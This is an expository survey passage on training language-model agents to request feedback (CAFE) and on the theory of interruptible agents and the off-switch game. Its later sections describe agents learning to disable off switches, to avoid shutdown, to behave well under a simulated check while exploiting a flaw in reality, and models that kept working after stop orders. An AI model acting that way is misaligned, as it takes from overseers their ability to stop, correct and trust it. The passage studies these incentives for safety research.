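In the methods described so far, feedback changes how the agent acts in later runs. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to ask for feedback that it can use in the current run. The agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. It can request feedback at any point, and the same model then acts as critic, reads the run so far and suggests what to do next.

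In one run, the agent had to identify a trail from its length, width, elevation gain, a structure from the 1800s and its distance from two airports. Its first search returned a page that pointed to Grand Junction, Colorado. The agent noticed it had misread the results, and it asked for feedback. The critic told it to combine the location with the other details, and the next search found the Old Kiln Trail. Without this training, the model assumed the trail was near Denver, kept searching there and gave the wrong answer.

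Training starts with the model's own failed runs. In each one, a stronger model finds the first turn that went wrong, inserts a request for feedback and a useful reply there, and continues the run. The training set contains only the repaired runs that reach the right answer, about 17,000 in all. This teaches the model how to ask for feedback but not when asking is worthwhile.

#### A reward for useful requests

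For the next stage, the model attempts each question eight times. Training compares the success rate of the runs that asked for feedback with that of the runs that did not. If $\hat{u}$ is the difference, the reward for run $i$ is

$$R_i = r_i + 0.5\,C_i\,\hat{u} - 0.05\,\max(n_i - 1,\, 0).$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n_i$ is the number of requests, and $C_i$ is 1 if the run contains any request and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages repeated requests.

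Suppose the agent asks for feedback in four of the eight runs and succeeds in three of them, but succeeds in only one of the other four. The difference in success rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so every run in which it asked gets a bonus of 0.25. If those runs had succeeded less often than the others, they would have received a penalty instead.

#### Before, during and after the request

GRPO turns each reward into credit by comparing it with the rest of the group, using the same formula as Caddie's training. In the example, a run that asked and succeeded has a reward of 1.25 and a credit of 1.09. GRPO would give that credit to every action in the run, including the mistakes that made the request necessary. This problem is likely to be common in CAFE, because the agent learned from the repaired runs to ask after something had gone wrong.

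CAFE therefore subtracts half of $\hat{u}$ from the credit of everything before the first request and adds the same amount to the credit of everything after the feedback.

| Part of the successful run | GRPO | CAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| The request | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| After the feedback | 1.09 | 1.34 |

The request keeps its credit because the reward already includes the bonus for asking. CAFE makes this change only if the run's credit is positive and asking helped on average. It also limits the size of the change and never lowers the credit below zero.

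The rule is crude because it treats everything before the request alike. If the trail question had been part of training, the search that first found Grand Junction would have lost credit, even though the later success depended on it.

Because the agent chooses when to ask, the estimate of how much asking helps can be too low if the agent asks mainly in runs that are going badly. The choice of training questions raises the estimate, because Liu and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one run that asked succeeded and at least one that didn't ask failed.

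#### Results

The table shows how often the agent's answer exactly matched the right one. The training questions came from 2Wiki, one of the seven test sets.

| Training | 2Wiki | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 44.8% | 38.1% |
| Repaired runs | 63.1% | 40.8% |
| Repaired runs, then GRPO | 80.6% | 49.7% |
| GRPO with the reward for useful requests | 83.2% | 50.8% |
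| GRPO with the shift in credit | 83.2% | 51.2% |
| GRPO with both | 83.4% | 51.9% |
| Full CAFE, which also trains the critic | 84.0% | 52.5% |

Ordinary training on final answers accounted for most of the improvement. CAFE added a further 2.8 points on average and improved results on all seven test sets. The test sets contain about 3,100 questions in total, so differences of a point or less between versions could be chance. CAFE also reduced the share of answers with claims that the agent's sources did not support, from 17.6% to 12.6%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder research test, the agent answered only 7.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.8% after GRPO.

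The shift in credit may help the agent stay selective. With only the reward for useful requests, the agent asked in nearly all of its attempts at a given question or in almost none of them. Its choices varied much more when the shift was added.

The critic also has to be retrained as the agent learns. Like Caddie, this critic learns from how runs end, and every 100 training steps it learns to prefer feedback from successful runs over feedback from failed runs that had started similarly. Its feedback mostly concerned misread search results early in training and more often concerned repeated queries later. From the third of five rounds on, each version of the agent did best with the critic from the same round. Feedback suited to the agent's early mistakes may therefore be of little use a few rounds later.

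### When interruptions become part of the lesson

A person may have to stop an agent during training to prevent damage. The agent may learn to avoid these interruptions if they lower its reward, or to seek them if they tend to raise it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines which learning methods avoid both problems.

In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one decision, going outside earns 1 without interruptions but an average of 0.5 with them. A robot that learns from these rewards stays inside, although its owner would prefer it to carry boxes.

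Orseau and Armstrong change how training treats the interruption. The system forces the robot to take a different action, such as returning empty-handed, and records that action as the robot's own. Training then assigns the reward of zero to returning rather than to carrying a box.

#### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that keep an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, they move the estimate a little toward the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next. In Q-learning, the new estimate is

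$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\bigl[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\bigr],$$

and in Sarsa it is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\bigl[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, even if a person forced it. Safe Sarsa, which Orseau and Armstrong propose, uses the value of an action drawn from the policy the robot would have followed without the interruption.

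The table shows the three methods applied to a simplified version of the warehouse, with no discounting. Carrying a box is worth 1 and returning empty-handed is worth 0.

| Method | Next action in the update | Learned value of going outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Carry, the best action | 1 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | Carry half the time, return half the time | 0.5 | Stay inside and sort |
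| Safe Sarsa | Carry, the robot's own choice | 1 | Go outside |

The guarantee doesn't hold if interruptions become near-certain too quickly, because a robot interrupted on every trip would never find out that carrying a box earns 1. The proof for these methods also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. An irreversible action breaks this assumption unless someone resets the environment.

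#### The cost of ignoring interruptions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four methods in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal, but the agent could disable the off switch on the way. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random.

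| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next choice | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of an agent and favor the ones with the highest total reward. Agents trained this way or with ordinary Sarsa learned to avoid both the supervisor and the whisky, because both would interfere with their later actions. Agents trained with the other two methods ignored both. An agent that ignores interruptions can therefore also ignore damage to itself, unless the designers record that damage as a change in the world instead of a change in the agent's actions.

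In a further test, a supervisor checked the agent in a simulation before letting it act for real, and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the task. The agent trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught it every time. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The Q-learning agent ignored oversight and earned less, but its fault was easy to see.

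### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning about interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take the opposite approach and ask when an agent that understands the off switch would want to leave it working. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

1. act without asking, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person
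2. propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the agent off
3. switch itself off, which is worth 0

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example in which an assistant might book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves only when the booking has positive value to her. This happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. When she refuses, the value is 0, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is the expected loss that Alice prevents by refusing.

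If the person always chooses correctly, the advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\bigr\}.$$

The benefit of asking before acting is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. But it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. For example, if a booking is worth between −10 and 90, acting without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. An agent that learns more about its user during a long run may therefore have less reason to accept a correction near the end.

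#### The main objection

The argument holds only if the person's answer is a reliable guide to what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. If the agent is sure what the person wants and thinks the person might choose badly, it has a reason to stop them from interfering.

Neth adds that the agent may misunderstand a sensible answer. Suppose the assistant hears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with probability $\varepsilon$. In the first hotel example, asking is then worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$, so it beats booking outright until the error rate reaches 31%. In the second, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so the assistant books without asking if the error rate is above 1.2%.

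An agent that cares especially about the worst case may also avoid information, because the information could mislead it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* adds a case where the agent knows things the person does not. The agent then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational.

Designers could make the agent less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents with more uncertainty than the evidence justified were less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. In their model, the off switch is also the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. An agent with other sources may gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs from them, and then deciding for itself.

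### What carries over to language-model agents

The results on step-level credit and CAFE come from language models, though fairly small ones. It is less clear that the theory of interruptions applies to language models. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible, and GRPO is one of these methods. Langlois and Everitt found that methods that maximize total reward take interruptions into account, but they did not test language models.

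Suppose GRPO trains on eight runs of the warehouse example. Four sort boxes and earn 0.6 each. The other four go outside, where two earn 1 and two are interrupted and earn 0. The average across all eight is 0.55. Sorting earns more than this and going outside earns less, at 0.5 on average, so training would favor staying inside. Similarly, if a supervisor stops a coding agent whenever it runs a certain command, and stopped runs earn nothing, training may favor reaching the same result in a way the supervisor does not notice.

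Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted runs out of training can introduce its own bias, so it is not a safe remedy. Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the agent for the reward it lost. In the warehouse, an interrupted run would then earn 1, so going outside would keep its full value. For a language-model agent, someone would have to estimate what the run would have earned, which is difficult if it was heading for a mistake.

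Some language models have kept working after a stop order in tests, but such behavior need not come from interruptions in training.

The off-switch game applies even less directly. It describes an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected value, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously matches this rule. Telling a model that it is uncertain about its user's wishes does not give it the incentive that the game's agent has. CAFE's agent asks for feedback because asking raised its reward in training. If the feedback stopped helping, the same training would teach it to stop asking.
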